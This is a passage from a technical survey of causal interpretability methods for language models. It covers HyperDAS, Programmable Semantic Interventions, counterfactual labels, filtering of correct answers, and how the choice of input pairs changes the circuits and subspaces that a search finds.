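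The simplest protection is to choose the layer and position on one set of pairs and compute the final score on another, so that a lucky fit to the first set doesn't inflate the score. Tanyel and Ayvaz do this when they use training pairs to find the direction with the largest effect and test pairs to measure that effect.

### Anchors and interpolation

Role names cover only a few positions, but scanning a whole prompt requires a match for every token. Rios-Sialer and colleagues match every token in long prompts about investments, in which the time limits and rewards take different numbers of tokens. Each prompt has the same section headings, such as "TASK", "CONSTRAINT" and "ACTION". Their program uses these headings as anchors, along with the option labels, rewards and times. Between two anchors, it matches each position to the one the same fraction of the way along in the other prompt.

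If a segment runs from position a to position b in one prompt, and from a′ to b′ in the other, the partner of position p is

p′ = a′ + (p − a) / (b − a) × (b′ − a′)

Suppose "CONSTRAINT" is at position 40 in both prompts, while "ACTION" is at 46 in the first and 49 in the second. Position 44 in the first prompt then corresponds to

40 + (44 − 40) / (46 − 40) × (49 − 40) = 46

Position 43 in the first prompt corresponds to position 44.5 in the second, which isn't a token, so the program must round. Six steps in the first prompt cover nine in the second, so some tokens in the second prompt aren't matched to any token in the first.

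The formula assumes that the text between two anchors develops at the same rate in both prompts. This assumption is reasonable for short fields with the same structure, such as "6 months" and "10 years". If one prompt gives a limit of "three months" and the other "two and a half years", the ends of the phrases match, but the words in between may not. Adding anchors reduces this error, so the method works best on highly structured prompts.

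*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* applies a looser version to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. The original request and the jailbreak can have any form, because the method repeats or drops token states from the original until it has as many as the jailbreak, and matches them one to one. Only the start and end of the two prompts are sure to line up. If the jailbreak hides the request in the last line of a long story, most of the story will receive states from unrelated parts of the original.

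### Letting a network choose the positions

HyperDAS learns the positions instead of taking them from the researcher. It uses a hypernetwork, a second network whose outputs determine the intervention on the first. It works on one layer at a time:

1. The hypernetwork reads a description of the variable, such as "the country of a city", together with the hidden states from both runs.
2. It gives a score to every combination of a base token and a source token. Each base token also has a score for being left alone.
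3. A softmax turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1, and the method uses them to build a replacement state for each base token.
4. It swaps a learned subspace of that replacement into the base, as in DAS.

With G(b, c) for the weight between base token b and source token c, the replacement state is

h_new(b) = G(b, none) × h_base(b) + sum over c of G(b, c) × h_source(c)

For the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", a clean solution gives the pair "nna" and "Paris" a weight of 1 and does not intervene on any other base token.

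Training needs gradual weights because gradient descent can't adjust an all-or-nothing choice. At evaluation, Sun and colleagues make the choice discrete by keeping a match only if its weight is the highest for both tokens. A solution that relies on mixtures then falls apart, so they add a sparsity loss during training. For each source token, it sums the weights over all base tokens and penalizes the sum if it exceeds 1:

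sparsity loss = average over c of S(c) if S(c) > 1, otherwise 0, where S(c) = sum over b of G(b, c)

Without this loss, the hypernetwork copies the last token of the source's entity into most of the base tokens. When the loss penalizes too heavily, the hypernetwork blends all the hidden states. In one comparison, versions with no penalty, a moderate penalty and a heavy penalty all scored about 94 percent with gradual weights. When each token could be matched to only one other, the version with no penalty did badly and the one with a heavy penalty failed completely.

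A stronger sparsity loss leads to more blending, which the formula allows because it only discourages reusing one source token many times. If ten source tokens each give a weight of 0.1 to each of ten base tokens, each source token's weights sum to exactly 1 and the penalty is zero, even though every base token mixes ten source tokens. Sun and colleagues deal with this by introducing the penalty gradually in the second half of training.

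The hypernetwork can also detect when the base prompt is a query for a country but the description specifies latitude. It can then leave every token unchanged, which passes the isolation test without separating the two attributes. Sun and colleagues prevent this by hiding the first mention of the attribute in the base prompt, and every base token after it, from the hypernetwork.

HyperDAS was tested with Llama-3 8B on RAVEL, which checks whether a swap changes the target attribute (Cause) and preserves the others (Iso). The baseline is multi-task DAS, which always swaps the last token of the entity's name. The symmetric variant of HyperDAS must score base and source tokens by the same rule, while the asymmetric variant can use a different rule for each. All figures are percentages, and the last column averages the combined score over RAVEL's five entity types.

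| Method | Cities, Cause | Cities, Iso | All entity types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-task DAS | 55.8 | 77.9 | 76.0 |
| HyperDAS, asymmetric | 70.8 | 93.9 | 84.7 |
| HyperDAS, symmetric | 76.9 | 90.9 | 76.9 |
| Asymmetric, one network for all types | 58.8 | 90.5 | 80.7 |
| Symmetric, one network for all types | 16.8 | 94.7 | 54.8 |

The asymmetric variant has the best average, but most of its lead over the symmetric one comes from one entity type, verbs. On cities, the symmetric variant is slightly better, with a combined score of 83.9 against 82.4.

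Choosing better positions may explain only part of the gain over multi-task DAS. On cities with three-token names, the symmetric variant consistently favors the last token in both inputs, which multi-task DAS also uses. HyperDAS also adapts its subspace to each pair and selects more than one token 53 percent of the time, and either could account for much of the improvement. Choosing positions was not enough on its own. When Sun and colleagues removed the subspace and swapped whole states at the selected positions, Cause fell to 0.8 percent and Iso rose to 97.4 percent, about what an intervention with no effect would score.

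On the same three-token names, the asymmetric variant took the source state from the last token in at least 95 percent of cases, but usually wrote it into the second-to-last token of the base. It therefore picks different tokens in the same text depending on whether that text is the base or the source. This makes it harder to tell where the model stores the country, because if the variable had one location, reading it and replacing it should involve the same token. The model also would not normally compute a state from the end of one name in the middle of another. The higher average score shows that the method changes the answer effectively, but it is weaker evidence about how the model itself represents the country.

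The chosen positions also change with depth. In the middle layers, HyperDAS mostly picks the entity in both inputs. In the deep layers, it still reads from the entity in the source but often writes to other base tokens, including punctuation in prompts formatted as data records. A possible reason is that later positions, which can attend to the city under the causal mask, may already have read it by then, so changing the city's own state comes too late. The punctuation would then be a convenient place to influence the answer, even if the model doesn't normally keep the country there.

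## Counterfactual labels, filtering and the value of curated pairing

Once the positions match, the researcher can carry out the swap, but needs an expected answer to score it. In most of the experiments so far, this label is the output of a causal model run on both inputs. Other methods build the label from the language model's own output on the source. The choice of label affects which sites score well and whether the researcher can use inputs that the language model gets wrong.

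### Where the label can come from

In one multiple-choice pair, the base has options labeled X, C, P and A, with the second correct, and the source has options labeled K, B, Q and D, with the fourth correct. The variable under test is the position of the correct option.

| Origin of the label | Target for the base | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Causal model's output | A | The language model found the correct position in both runs |
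| Source prompt's own next token | D | The variable determines the whole answer |
| Language model's probabilities over a list of answers | Mostly A, with some probability on X, C and P | These probabilities reflect the variable |

To use a causal model, the researcher must write down an algorithm before studying the language model. The label then describes what an error-free system would do. This was not a problem in the original DAS experiments because the networks Geiger and colleagues studied made no errors on their tasks.

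Muratore and Mathis point out that IIA uses only the causal model's output, not its variables or mechanisms. A researcher who can specify the expected output another way therefore doesn't need the full algorithm. For option position, the rule can simply be that after the intervention, the model should answer the base input with the option in the same position as the source's answer. This rule still contains a hypothesis about how position affects the answer, but it doesn't specify how the model finds the position.

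The source's own next token is the easiest label to obtain, and CausalGym uses it throughout. It is also the right label for some variables. For example, if the variable is the answer's letter, MIB's causal model also gives D, the source's next token. But training toward D to find the position variable would reward a subspace that carries the letter instead.

CDAS, a method for steering models that Bao and colleagues published in 2026, uses a softer version of this target. As Muratore and Mathis describe it, CDAS records the model's output distribution on prompts that bring out a concept, then trains the intervention to reproduce that distribution. The inputs come from contrasting sets of prompts, so the researcher needs to know which set each prompt belongs to but not its correct answer. Matching the whole distribution preserves the model's uncertainty, which matching a single token would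 not. But the target still includes everything else that affected the source's output, so it can't separate a variable from a finished answer unless the prompts separate them. This limitation matters less for steering, which aims to produce a behavior, than for locating a variable.

### Rewriting the source's answer

A researcher can also translate the language model's answer to the source into the terms of the base. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) did this in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* for prompts that teach a task through a few worked examples. They proposed that the model first works out the answer and then converts it into the label words used in the examples.

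In one experiment, the examples in the source use "true" and "false", while those in the base use "cat" for true and "dog" for false. If the model answers "true" to the source and "dog" to the base, the label for the swap is "cat". The truth value comes from the source run and the word for it from the base, so neither run alone would produce "cat".

Tao and colleagues swapped the whole state at the last token, one layer at a time. In Gemma-7B, swaps in layers 1 to 17 mostly left the answer as "dog". Swaps in layers 18 to 20 produced the translated answer in at least 70 percent of cases for nearly all sets of label words. Swaps from layer 21 on increasingly produced the source's own word, "true".

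The choice of label would therefore change which layer a search selects, even though the swaps and the model's outputs would be the same. Layers 18 to 20 score best when the label is "cat", but the late layers would score best if the label were the source's next token, because they already hold the finished word.

### Keeping only the inputs the model answers correctly

Causal-model labels can be misleading when the language model makes a mistake. Suppose it answers 87 to the source 30+47, as if there were a carry. The site under test might then hold a carry of 1. Swapping that value into the base 17+25 should leave the answer at 42, but the causal model predicts 32 because the true carry in the source is 0. The experiment would count this as a failure even though the site held the carry the language model used. An error on the base can also mislead, since the language model may miss the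 predicted answer for reasons unrelated to the swap.

This is why Mueller and colleagues drop the pairs in which the model gets either input wrong. They also argue that a mechanistic analysis means little unless the model can do the task. Tao and colleagues generally apply a looser filter. They keep combinations of model and task with accuracy above 70 percent, so that success is unlikely to be luck. This rule removed both of their 7-billion-parameter models from one difficult data set, but it leaves individual wrong answers in the combinations that pass.

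Filtering by pair can discard a lot of data. Gemma-2 answers 65 percent of MIB's addition questions correctly. If errors on the base and source were independent, it would get both right in 0.65², or 42 percent, of random pairs. The remaining pairs may also be unrepresentative. For example, if accuracy were 80 percent on sums without a carry and 47 percent on sums with one (about 65 percent overall), the filter would lower the share of inputs with a carry from 45 to 32 percent. The chance that two random inputs agree on the carry would then rise from about 50 to 56 percent, and the no-change score would rise with it.

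The result also depends on what counts as a correct answer. On indirect object identification, Llama-3.1 gave the right name in 71 percent of cases when it could output any token, but it ranked the right name above the wrong one in every case. A filter based on free output would therefore discard 29 percent of the prompts. If the causal model predicts which name ranks higher, the ranking is the better test.

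A high score on filtered pairs supports a claim only about the inputs that the model handles successfully. For Gemma-2, it would not show what happens in the other 35 percent of sums, where the model might compute the wrong carry, compute the right one but fail to use it, or use another method altogether. Pîslar and colleagues found that different algorithms accounted for different inputs in three-number sums. If something similar happens here, the filter may select the inputs on which one algorithm works. Mueller and colleagues suggest that later versions of the benchmark could also try to explain failures, which would require labels that allow for the model's mistakes.

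### An answer list and a rule in place of an algorithm

Programmable Semantic Interventions (PSI), the method of Muratore and Mathis, takes its targets from the language model. The researcher supplies two things, which together make up what they call a semantic program:

- an answer list, with one possible answer to the prompt for each value of the variable
- a transport rule, which says how the probabilities of those answers should change after a swap

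For option position, the answer list is the prompt's own labels in order. Suppose that in the base the model gives "C" a probability of 0.70 and "X", "P" and "A" 0.05 each, for a total of 0.85. Dividing each probability by this total gives a distribution over the four positions, (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06), which Muratore and Mathis call the reading.

The simplest transport rule replaces the base's reading with the source's. If the source's reading is (0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.80), the base should give 80 percent of its listed probability to its fourth label, A. The source's fourth label is D, but the rule still applies because readings are indexed by position, not by letter.

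Another rule handles pairs that shouldn't change. With γ = 1 when the base asks for the attribute under intervention and γ = 0 otherwise, the target is

target = γ × (source's reading) + (1 − γ) × (base's reading)

Training then proceeds much as in DAS. The method matches bases and sources at random, with no prompt matched to itself, and learns a subspace whose swap produces the target. The loss is the cross-entropy between the target t and the probabilities of the listed answers after the swap. With q for the new reading and Z for the total probability of the listed answers, it equals

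loss = H(t) + KL(t ‖ q) − log Z

H(t) is the entropy of the target, which training can't change. KL(t ‖ q) measures how far the reading is from the target, and −log Z penalizes the model for moving probability to answers outside the list. Muratore and Mathis drop the last term for most tasks. In their multiple-choice test, dropping it gave 90.8 percent, versus 89.0 percent with the full loss. They keep it for addition, where an answer has several tokens and the model can easily drift to an unlisted number.

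With this kind of target, the source's reading may reflect a preference for certain letters as well as the position. If the model tends to favor "B", the second option in the source gets extra probability, and training pushes the base toward its own second option. Such preferences should mostly average out if letters are assigned randomly, but not if every prompt uses the letters A to D in the same order.

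With the answer list, the researcher can also request an answer without a source input. Muratore and Mathis trained a second component that changes the state within the subspace to produce a requested reading. The model gave the requested answer 94.8 percent of the time for option position and 63.7 percent of the time for the carry, where chance is 50 percent. Training for both purposes lowered the IIA for option position by 1.9 points, so they left this component out of the runs used to locate variables.

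### What the pair list contributes

Because PSI can train on any suitable pair of base and source inputs, Muratore and Mathis could vary the labels and the pairing separately. They tested this on option position in Gemma-2 2B, using 16 directions at the last token in layer 17. The table gives MIB's score in percent, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Matching | Pool of sources | Model-derived targets | Causal-model labels |
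|---|---|---|---|
| MIB's pair list | The list's sources | 89.94 | 91.40 |
| Shuffled list | The list's sources | 89.87 | 90.06 |
| Random | The list's 108 base prompts | 84.24 | – |
| Random | All 383 usable prompts | 90.84 | – |

Shuffling the sources among the bases lowered the score by 0.07 points with model-derived targets and by 1.34 points with causal-model labels. Each test pair accounts for about 0.8 points, so even the larger drop is fewer than two pairs. Drawing the sources from the 108 base prompts instead of the list's separate sources lowered the score by another 5.63 points, or about seven pairs. In this narrow pool, causal-model labels did worse than model-derived targets.

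Random matching over all 383 prompts made up for the loss, reaching 90.84 percent compared with 91.40 percent for MIB's pairs and labels together. The standard deviations across seeds were 0.9 and 0.5 points. The random-matching run probably also had more training, since the listed batch size and number of passes give 768 updates for 383 prompts, while the runs on the pair list had 544. When Muratore and Mathis gave both methods 768 updates, in the comparison by kind of pair described earlier, DAS on MIB's pairs averaged only 1.5 points more than PSI. A version of PSI that also tries to preserve the total probability of the listed answers reached 92.0 percent, slightly more than DAS, so the methods perform about equally well here.

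Shuffling probably matters so little because every prompt has a correct position, so the rule gives a sensible target for any two prompts. MIB's list matches a question about salmon with another version of the same question. After shuffling, the source may be about coconuts, but the object's identity doesn't affect which position should be chosen.

Muratore and Mathis attribute the 5.63 points to the smaller pool, but the experiment doesn't separate the number of sources from their variety. In the examples Mueller and colleagues print, the original questions use the letters A to D, and only the altered versions use random letters. If the 108 base prompts follow this pattern, drawing the sources from them removes the variation in letters. Position and letter would then change together in training, and a subspace that carried the letter would fit just as well. This would also explain why the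 exact labels didn't help.

The full pool retains most of MIB's design. Before filtering, it had 440 prompts, which is consistent with 110 questions in four versions: the original, one with a new position, one with new letters and one with both. Random pairing therefore draws on prompts that already have the needed variation in position and letters. The experiment suggests that how these prompts are paired matters little, but it doesn't show that randomly pairing ordinary multiple-choice questions would give the same result.

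The detailed comparison also covers only one variable, one model and one site. Pairing mattered much more in MIB's search for the carry variable, where the more carefully matched pairs were the misleading ones. The altered letters already rule out the corresponding mistake for option position.

### Training on the model's mistakes

Model-derived targets allow training without the correctness filter. In the multiple-choice task, dropping the filter lowered PSI's score from 90.2 to 89.3 percent in Gemma-2 and from 99.6 to 97.8 percent in Qwen-2.5. The Qwen-2.5 result varied by about 3 points between seeds. The evaluation still used only pairs that the model answers correctly, so these scores don't show whether the subspace also works on pairs it answers incorrectly.

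Muratore and Mathis tested this with the easier ARC science questions. They trained on 2,241 questions and matched each with another at random. Gemma-2 answers 79.7 percent of these questions correctly. They then swapped states in 589 held-out pairs, including 111 in which Gemma-2 answers the source question incorrectly. A swap succeeded if it changed the model's answer to the base question to the answer Gemma-2 gives to the source question, whether or not that answer was correct.

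Suppose the correct answer to the source is D but the model chooses A. If a subspace faithfully carries the model's choice, the model should answer A on the base after the interchange. Training toward the correct answer penalizes A and rewards D, which the source state may not contain. The four training targets handle such cases differently. Apart from the first column of numbers, the table gives percentages, averaged over three seeds.

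| Training target | Distance from source's probabilities (KL) | All 589 pairs | 111 pairs with a wrong source | MIB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities (PSI) | 0.020 | 94.8 | 85.9 | 70.03 |
| Model's top answer and its probability, rest spread evenly | 0.028 | 95.2 | 84.7 | 69.95 |
| Model's top answer only | 0.117 | 92.9 | 79.3 | 68.27 |
| Correct answer | 0.090 | 92.4 | 72.1 | 71.45 |
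| No swap | 1.548 | 25.6 | 30.6 | – |

The targets differ most when the model's source answer is wrong. PSI transferred that answer in 85.9 percent of those cases, compared with 79.3 percent for training on the model's top answer and 72.1 percent for training on the correct answer. The gap between the highest and lowest figures is about 15 of the 111 pairs, although the lowest had a standard deviation of 5.6 points across seeds.

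Most of PSI's advantage over using the top answer alone comes from recording how confident the model was. Keeping the top answer's probability and spreading the rest evenly over the other three gave almost the same result as using all four probabilities. Even when Gemma-2 was right, it gave its top option only 78 percent on average, so a target of 100 percent overstates its confidence on many ordinary questions too.

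On MIB's own score, the order reverses, with training on correct answers at 71.45 percent and PSI at 70.03. The reversal is weak evidence against PSI, because MIB's filter and labels both favor a subspace trained toward correct answers, and the difference is about the same size as the variation between seeds (1.36 points for training on correct answers and 1.21 for PSI). For a claim about what the model's state contains, agreement with the model's own answer is also more relevant than MIB's score.

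Another limitation of the natural questions is that they normally use the letters A to D, so neither training nor the test on 589 pairs can distinguish the source's position from its letter. MIB's pairs with altered letters can distinguish the two, and all four subspaces scored only about 70 percent on them. In the main benchmark comparison, PSI reached 89 percent for the same variable and model at its best layer. The difference in layer may explain part of the gap, but a subspace that mixed position with letter would also score lower on MIB's pairs. The ARC result is therefore good evidence that the subspace carries the model's chosen answer, but weaker evidence that it carries the position.

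### When the answers are hard to list

Multiple-choice questions suit PSI because the prompt contains the possible answers. For cities, Muratore and Mathis used one list of all the countries, continents and languages in RAVEL, keeping only the first token of each name. The Wikipedia sources contain no question, so the method needs a separate question to get the source's reading from the model.

This reading was often uncertain. For the continent, the most probable listed answer was correct for only 43.8 percent of prompts. PSI scored below DAS for all three attributes in both models. At the best layer in Gemma-2, it reached 80 percent for continent, 5 points below DAS, and 60 percent for country, 7 points below. When the model's probabilities don't clearly indicate an attribute, a database label can be the better training target, even though it isn't based on the model's own predictions.

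For the carry in 47+28, the list contains 75, the sum with the carry, and 65, the sum without it. To write a program that computes both from the digits, the researcher must know how a carry affects a sum. That program would already contain most of the causal model that PSI was meant to replace.

The two-item list can also make the result look better than it is. At layer 19 of Gemma-2, the model preferred the predicted sum over the other listed sum in 71.3 percent of cases. When it could output any number, it gave the predicted sum in only 46.3 percent, because it often produced a number outside the list. Only the lower figure measures how often the swap produced the predicted behavior. As with DAS, PSI's scores for the carry don't show whether the subspace holds a carry or the tens digit of the answer.

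## How the location found depends on the pairs used

A search for a causal variable returns a layer, a token position and often a subspace. Researchers usually test the result on new pairs of the same kind as those used in the search, so the score doesn't show whether the result depends on the kind of pair. With a different kind, the same subspace might stop working, or a new search might return a different location.

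A language model may hold the same information at several layers, so a subspace found at layer 17 can work on new pairs even if a search on those pairs would choose layer 12. Two searches can also both choose layer 17 but find subspaces that fail on each other's pairs.

### New answer labels

Muratore and Mathis tested transfer by relabeling the options in multiple-choice questions. They froze subspaces for option position at layer 17 of Gemma-2 2B that had been trained on questions labeled with capital letters. They then changed the labels of the base and the source independently, to the lowercase letters a to d, the digits 1 to 4, or those digits in a random order for each prompt. The predicted answer was still the base's own label at the source's position.

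With lowercase labels in both inputs, every learned subspace scored 100 percent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because if the labels run from a to d in both inputs, the third option is c in each, and a swap that copied the source's letter would also score 100 percent.

Digits in the source make a better test, because the source's own answer, such as "3", isn't among the options of a base labeled with letters. With capital letters in the base, the learned subspaces still scored between 92.4 and 95.8 percent. In a separate test, Muratore and Mathis used lowercase letters in the source and capitals in the base, and none of the learned subspaces made the model output the lowercase letter.

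When the digits were in the base, the scores fell to between 45.3 and 49.3 percent. Without a swap, the model already gives the predicted answer on about 32 percent of pairs. If the swap left all of those answers unchanged, it succeeded on only about 20 to 25 percent of the remaining pairs. The model could do the task, since it answered 95.0 percent of digit-labeled questions correctly.

The asymmetry arises because the source run only has to place the position in the subspace, while the later layers of the base run have to use what the subspace holds to choose the answer. The source run does its part with either letter or digit labels, but the base run's later layers mostly fail to do theirs when the labels are digits. A test that relabeled only the sources would have missed this failure.

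Muratore and Mathis conclude that the model doesn't rely on this subspace alone when the base has digits. Their whole-state patching results at the same site suggest a more specific explanation. The table gives the percentage of predicted answers.

| Labels in the source | Capitals in the base | Lowercase in the base | Digits in the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 75.3 | 62.7 | 7.3 |
| Lowercase | 100.0 | 100.0 | 4.7 |
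| Digits | 86.0 | 79.3 | 49.3 |

With digits in both inputs, the third option is labeled 3 in each, so copying either the position or the label would give the predicted answer. Yet replacing the entire state succeeded on only 49.3 percent of pairs. The later layers probably still read much of the answer from other tokens in the base, which the swap didn't change. If so, a search on digit-labeled pairs might have picked a later layer or a different token. Muratore and Mathis didn't retrain any subspace on digits, so their results don't show whether it would have.

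The capitals row shows a different problem. When the source labeled its options with capital letters and the base used digits, whole-state patching made the model output the source's letter on 44 percent of pairs, although no option in the base had that label.

### Other languages and constructions

A change of language alters far more of the text than a change of labels. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, trained subspaces on sentences in one language and tested them in others. They used fifteen languages, four models with between 1 and 3.4 billion parameters, and three grammatical constructions:

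- agreement in number between subject and verb, as in "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are"
- agreement in gender between a name and a pronoun, as in "James lied because he" and "Mary lied because she"
- filler-gap sentences, in which a word such as "what" stands for a missing object later on

In the third construction, "I know that she saw" still needs an object, so a word such as "the" should follow, while "I know what she saw" is complete and can end with a period.

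Boguraev and colleagues used DAS to learn a single direction for each language, layer and position in the sentence. They trained each direction for 100 steps of four pairs each and tested it on 100 new pairs. They then applied directions trained on one language to another, for example from English to pairs of Italian sentences. With "L'uomo vicino alla tavola" ("The man near the table") as the base and the plural version as the source, the swap should move the model from "è" ("is") toward "sono" ("are").

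Their score measures how far the swap raises the probability of the source's next word relative to the base's. Unlike IIA, it doesn't measure how often the model's answer changed. By this measure, directions trained on one language had significantly more effect in other languages than two controls did, in all three constructions. One control used unrelated words as labels, as in CausalGym. The other tested each direction on the other two constructions, for example by using a direction for subject number to try to change a pronoun's gender. The directions therefore transferred better between languages than between these constructions.

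More closely related constructions may share more. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) applied the same kind of intervention to English filler-gap constructions, including questions and relative clauses, and concluded that language models process them in similar ways.

Transfer was also stronger between languages with similar grammar. Boguraev and colleagues used standard descriptions of each language's syntax to measure the distance between languages, then fitted a regression for each construction and sentence position. In all nine regressions, transfer was weaker between more distant languages. Language family was a less reliable guide. For filler-gap sentences, transfer within families was no stronger than transfer in general.

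The training label in this study is the source's own next word, so the direction found might hold the chosen word, such as "are". Such a direction could also work in Italian if the model represents "are" and "sono" similarly. To test this, Boguraev and colleagues gave the number and filler-gap sentences new grammatical continuations, and transfer remained broadly above the controls. This makes it less likely that the direction holds particular words, but it doesn't show whether the direction holds the subject's number or a number already assigned to the verb.

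The study also provides less evidence about location than about transfer. Its main comparison takes the highest score over layers separately for each pair of languages, so the best layer for transfer from English to English may differ from the best layer for transfer from English to Bulgarian. A high score shows that a direction trained at some layer works in both languages, but not that both languages have the same best layer.

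Tests of this kind go back at least to *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which introduced Boundless DAS, a version of DAS that also learns how many directions to swap. Wu, Geiger and colleagues used it to study how Alpaca, an instruction-following model, decides whether a price lies within a stated range. They reported that the subspaces they found still worked after changes to the inputs and the instructions.

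### Two corruptions of one sentence

The studies discussed so far keep a subspace fixed and apply it to new pairs. Other researchers keep the model and task fixed, run the search with different source inputs, and compare the components it selects. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) finds that the choice of source largely determines whether a whole group of attention heads looks important.

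They studied indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They compared two ways of corrupting such a sentence to make a source:

- Replace every name with a new one and use three different names, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". No name occurs twice.
- Exchange the two names. One name still occurs twice.

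They ranked each of the 144 attention heads by running the model on the original sentence, replacing that head's output with its output on the corrupted sentence, and measuring how much the model's preference for the right name fell. The top 26 is a natural cutoff because the circuit that Wang and colleagues published for this task has 26 heads.

When the source uses three different names, the circuit's four induction heads rank 2nd, 8th, 9th and 22nd. An induction head attends from a token to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the same token, and in this circuit these heads help detect that a name has been repeated. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, all four would drop out of the top 26 if the source exchanged the names instead. They don't give a full ranking for exchanged names, so it is unclear how far below 26th the heads would rank.

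The likely reason is that the two kinds of source differ in whether they repeat a name. The induction heads do the same thing on the original sentence in both cases. If the source repeats no name, their output there is different, and swapping it in removes the signal that "John" occurred twice. If the source exchanges the names, both sentences contain a repeated name, so the swap leaves much of that signal unchanged.

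### Reversing the base and the source

The ranking can change even when the two sentences stay the same. Vaidvanathan and colleagues also ran the model on the corrupted sentence and inserted each head's output from the original one, which reverses the roles of base and source. The table shows the effects for four heads with the three-name corruption, with ranks among all 144 heads in brackets. Each effect is a change in the logit difference, how much higher the model scores the right name than the wrong one before converting scores to probabilities.

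| Head | Role in the circuit | Original sentence as base | Corrupted sentence as base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 5, head 5 | Induction | 1.08 (2) | 0.02 (19) |
| Layer 6, head 9 | Induction | 0.44 (8) | 0.00 (52) |
| Layer 9, head 9 | Copies the name to the output | 0.29 (12) | 2.58 (1) |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Copies the name to the output | −0.47 (142) | 1.09 (2) |

The induction heads matter only when the rest of the model is processing a sentence with a repeated name. Their output has almost no effect when inserted into a run without one, because the effect depends on other heads that lack the input they need in that run. The heads that copy the name show the opposite pattern. When the original sentence is the base, removing the output of one of them barely reduces performance or even improves it, partly because other heads compensate.

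The gap between the two measurements is an interaction between the head and everything that bypasses it. Let Y(original) and Y(corrupted) be the logit differences with no swap, and let the other two terms be the results of swapping the head:

interaction = Y(original) − Y(corrupted, head from original) − Y(original, head from corrupted) + Y(corrupted)

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove an upper bound on its size:

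|interaction| ≤ ‖change in the head's output‖ × ‖change in the rest of the state‖ × maximum curvature

The curvature measures how far the later layers' response to changes in the state departs from a straight line. The other two factors shrink when the two inputs are similar, so similar inputs should give nearly the same ranking in both directions. The results in GPT-2 Small fit this prediction. The rank correlation between the two directions was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the source changes one word, and 0.919 for exchanged names. With three different names it was 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 Medium it was only 0.15.

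Exchanging the names gives a consistent ranking, but the ranking omits the induction heads. The two directions can agree simply because the pairs vary too little to bring out part of the mechanism, so the most similar pairs are not necessarily the best.

These results measure the average effect of swapping whole heads, with no causal model and no predicted answer, so they don't show how much the best site for DAS would move with different pairs. Test models with a known algorithm may also fail to reveal the problem. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 small transformers compiled from programs, and the interactions were practically zero in 99 of them.

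### Four counterfactuals in a protein model

A study of protein models found much less dependence on the source. Protein language models read chains of amino acids in place of words. Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Meets Biology*, studied how two of them complete a chain in which the same segment occurs twice. The researchers hid one amino acid in one copy, and the model could recover it from the other copy. To make a source, they altered the other copy, and in the larger model, ESM-3, they compared four ways of doing so:

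- replace every amino acid with the one most similar to it, judged by how often evolution substitutes one for the other
- replace half of them with the least similar ones
- shuffle the segment
- hide the whole segment

For each method of altering the input, Pomerants and colleagues looked for the smallest circuit, or set of attention heads and feedforward layers, that kept 85 percent of the model's performance when every other component took its value from the source. Substituting similar amino acids gave the smallest circuits. The other methods gave larger circuits that contained most of the same components. A circuit found with one kind of source also kept a comparable share of performance when they tested it with another kind. They conclude that the choice of source affects the size of the circuit more than the mechanism it reveals.

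Shuffling the segment also found 83 percent of the individual neurons found by substituting similar amino acids. Among neurons that respond to a biological property, such as a group of chemically similar amino acids, the figure was 73.5 percent. Some of the mismatch is probably noise, because results also varied between searches that used substitution alone. Five such searches on different random samples selected 9,461 neurons in total, and only 3,394 of them appeared in at least four searches.

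This doesn't contradict the GPT-2 result, because all four protein counterfactuals disrupt the repeat. Pomerants and colleagues also tried altering only a fifth of the segment, but this affected the model's predictions less, and they didn't use it to search for circuits. They kept only sequences whose altered copy changed the prediction. None of the four methods puts the same new segment in both places, which would keep a repeat in the source and so be a closer parallel to exchanging the names.

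### Different circuits from repeated searches

Two searches can select different components even when the model does the same thing on both sets of inputs. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a copying task in which the model sees five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and should respond with the target. To make the source, they replaced the repeated words with random ones.

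One study kept the task the same and varied how common the words were in the models' training data. It extracted 75 circuits, three for each combination of five Pythia models and five word sets (four frequency bands and a mixed control). The search method starts with every connection between components and removes those that have little effect on the output.

Makou and colleagues found different circuits for different word-frequency bands, with larger circuits for rare words, but no reliable evidence that the models process rare and common words differently. Connections found in only one band also helped in the others, and internal states from one band could replace those from another. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99 percent of the circuit's performance. Even repeated searches within one band returned different circuits, probably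 because many connections can replace one another and the search picks only some of them.

To check that these tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or recall a memorized answer, depending on a cue. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that copying and recall used different components, and the same circuit comparison detected the difference.

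Makou and colleagues made one decision about each connection for all token positions and didn't look at features inside components, so their null result leaves open whether word frequency changes the token position or subspace that a DAS search would choose. They also cite work on indirect objects by Franco and colleagues (2026), in which the same attention head carried different internal signals in different sentence templates. Two searches could therefore find the same head but need different subspaces.

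Comparisons between pair distributions need a baseline from repeated searches on different samples of one distribution. Suppose a search on letter-labeled questions and a search on digit-labeled questions share 50 percent of their selected features. That overlap would be evidence of a real difference if two searches on different letter-labeled samples shared 90 percent, but not if they shared only 55 percent.

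*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that gradient-based estimates of a component's importance vary widely between inputs, which is another reason for this baseline. The evidence is indirect because the study varied the strength of added noise and did not compare different kinds of real source input.

### Whether the pairs define the question

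One way to interpret these results is that the choice of pairs determines what the intervention tests. Sources without a repeated name are used to find heads that respond to the repetition, and sources with exchanged names are used to find heads that depend on who the names are, so the locations found can differ without conflicting. On this view, a reported location is incomplete without a description of the pairs.

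The opposing view is that a real mechanism should still appear after reasonable changes to the pairs. If a variable appears at layer 17 for one phrasing and disappears for another, the search may have found a feature of the phrasing. The transfer between languages suggests that at least some findings pass this test.

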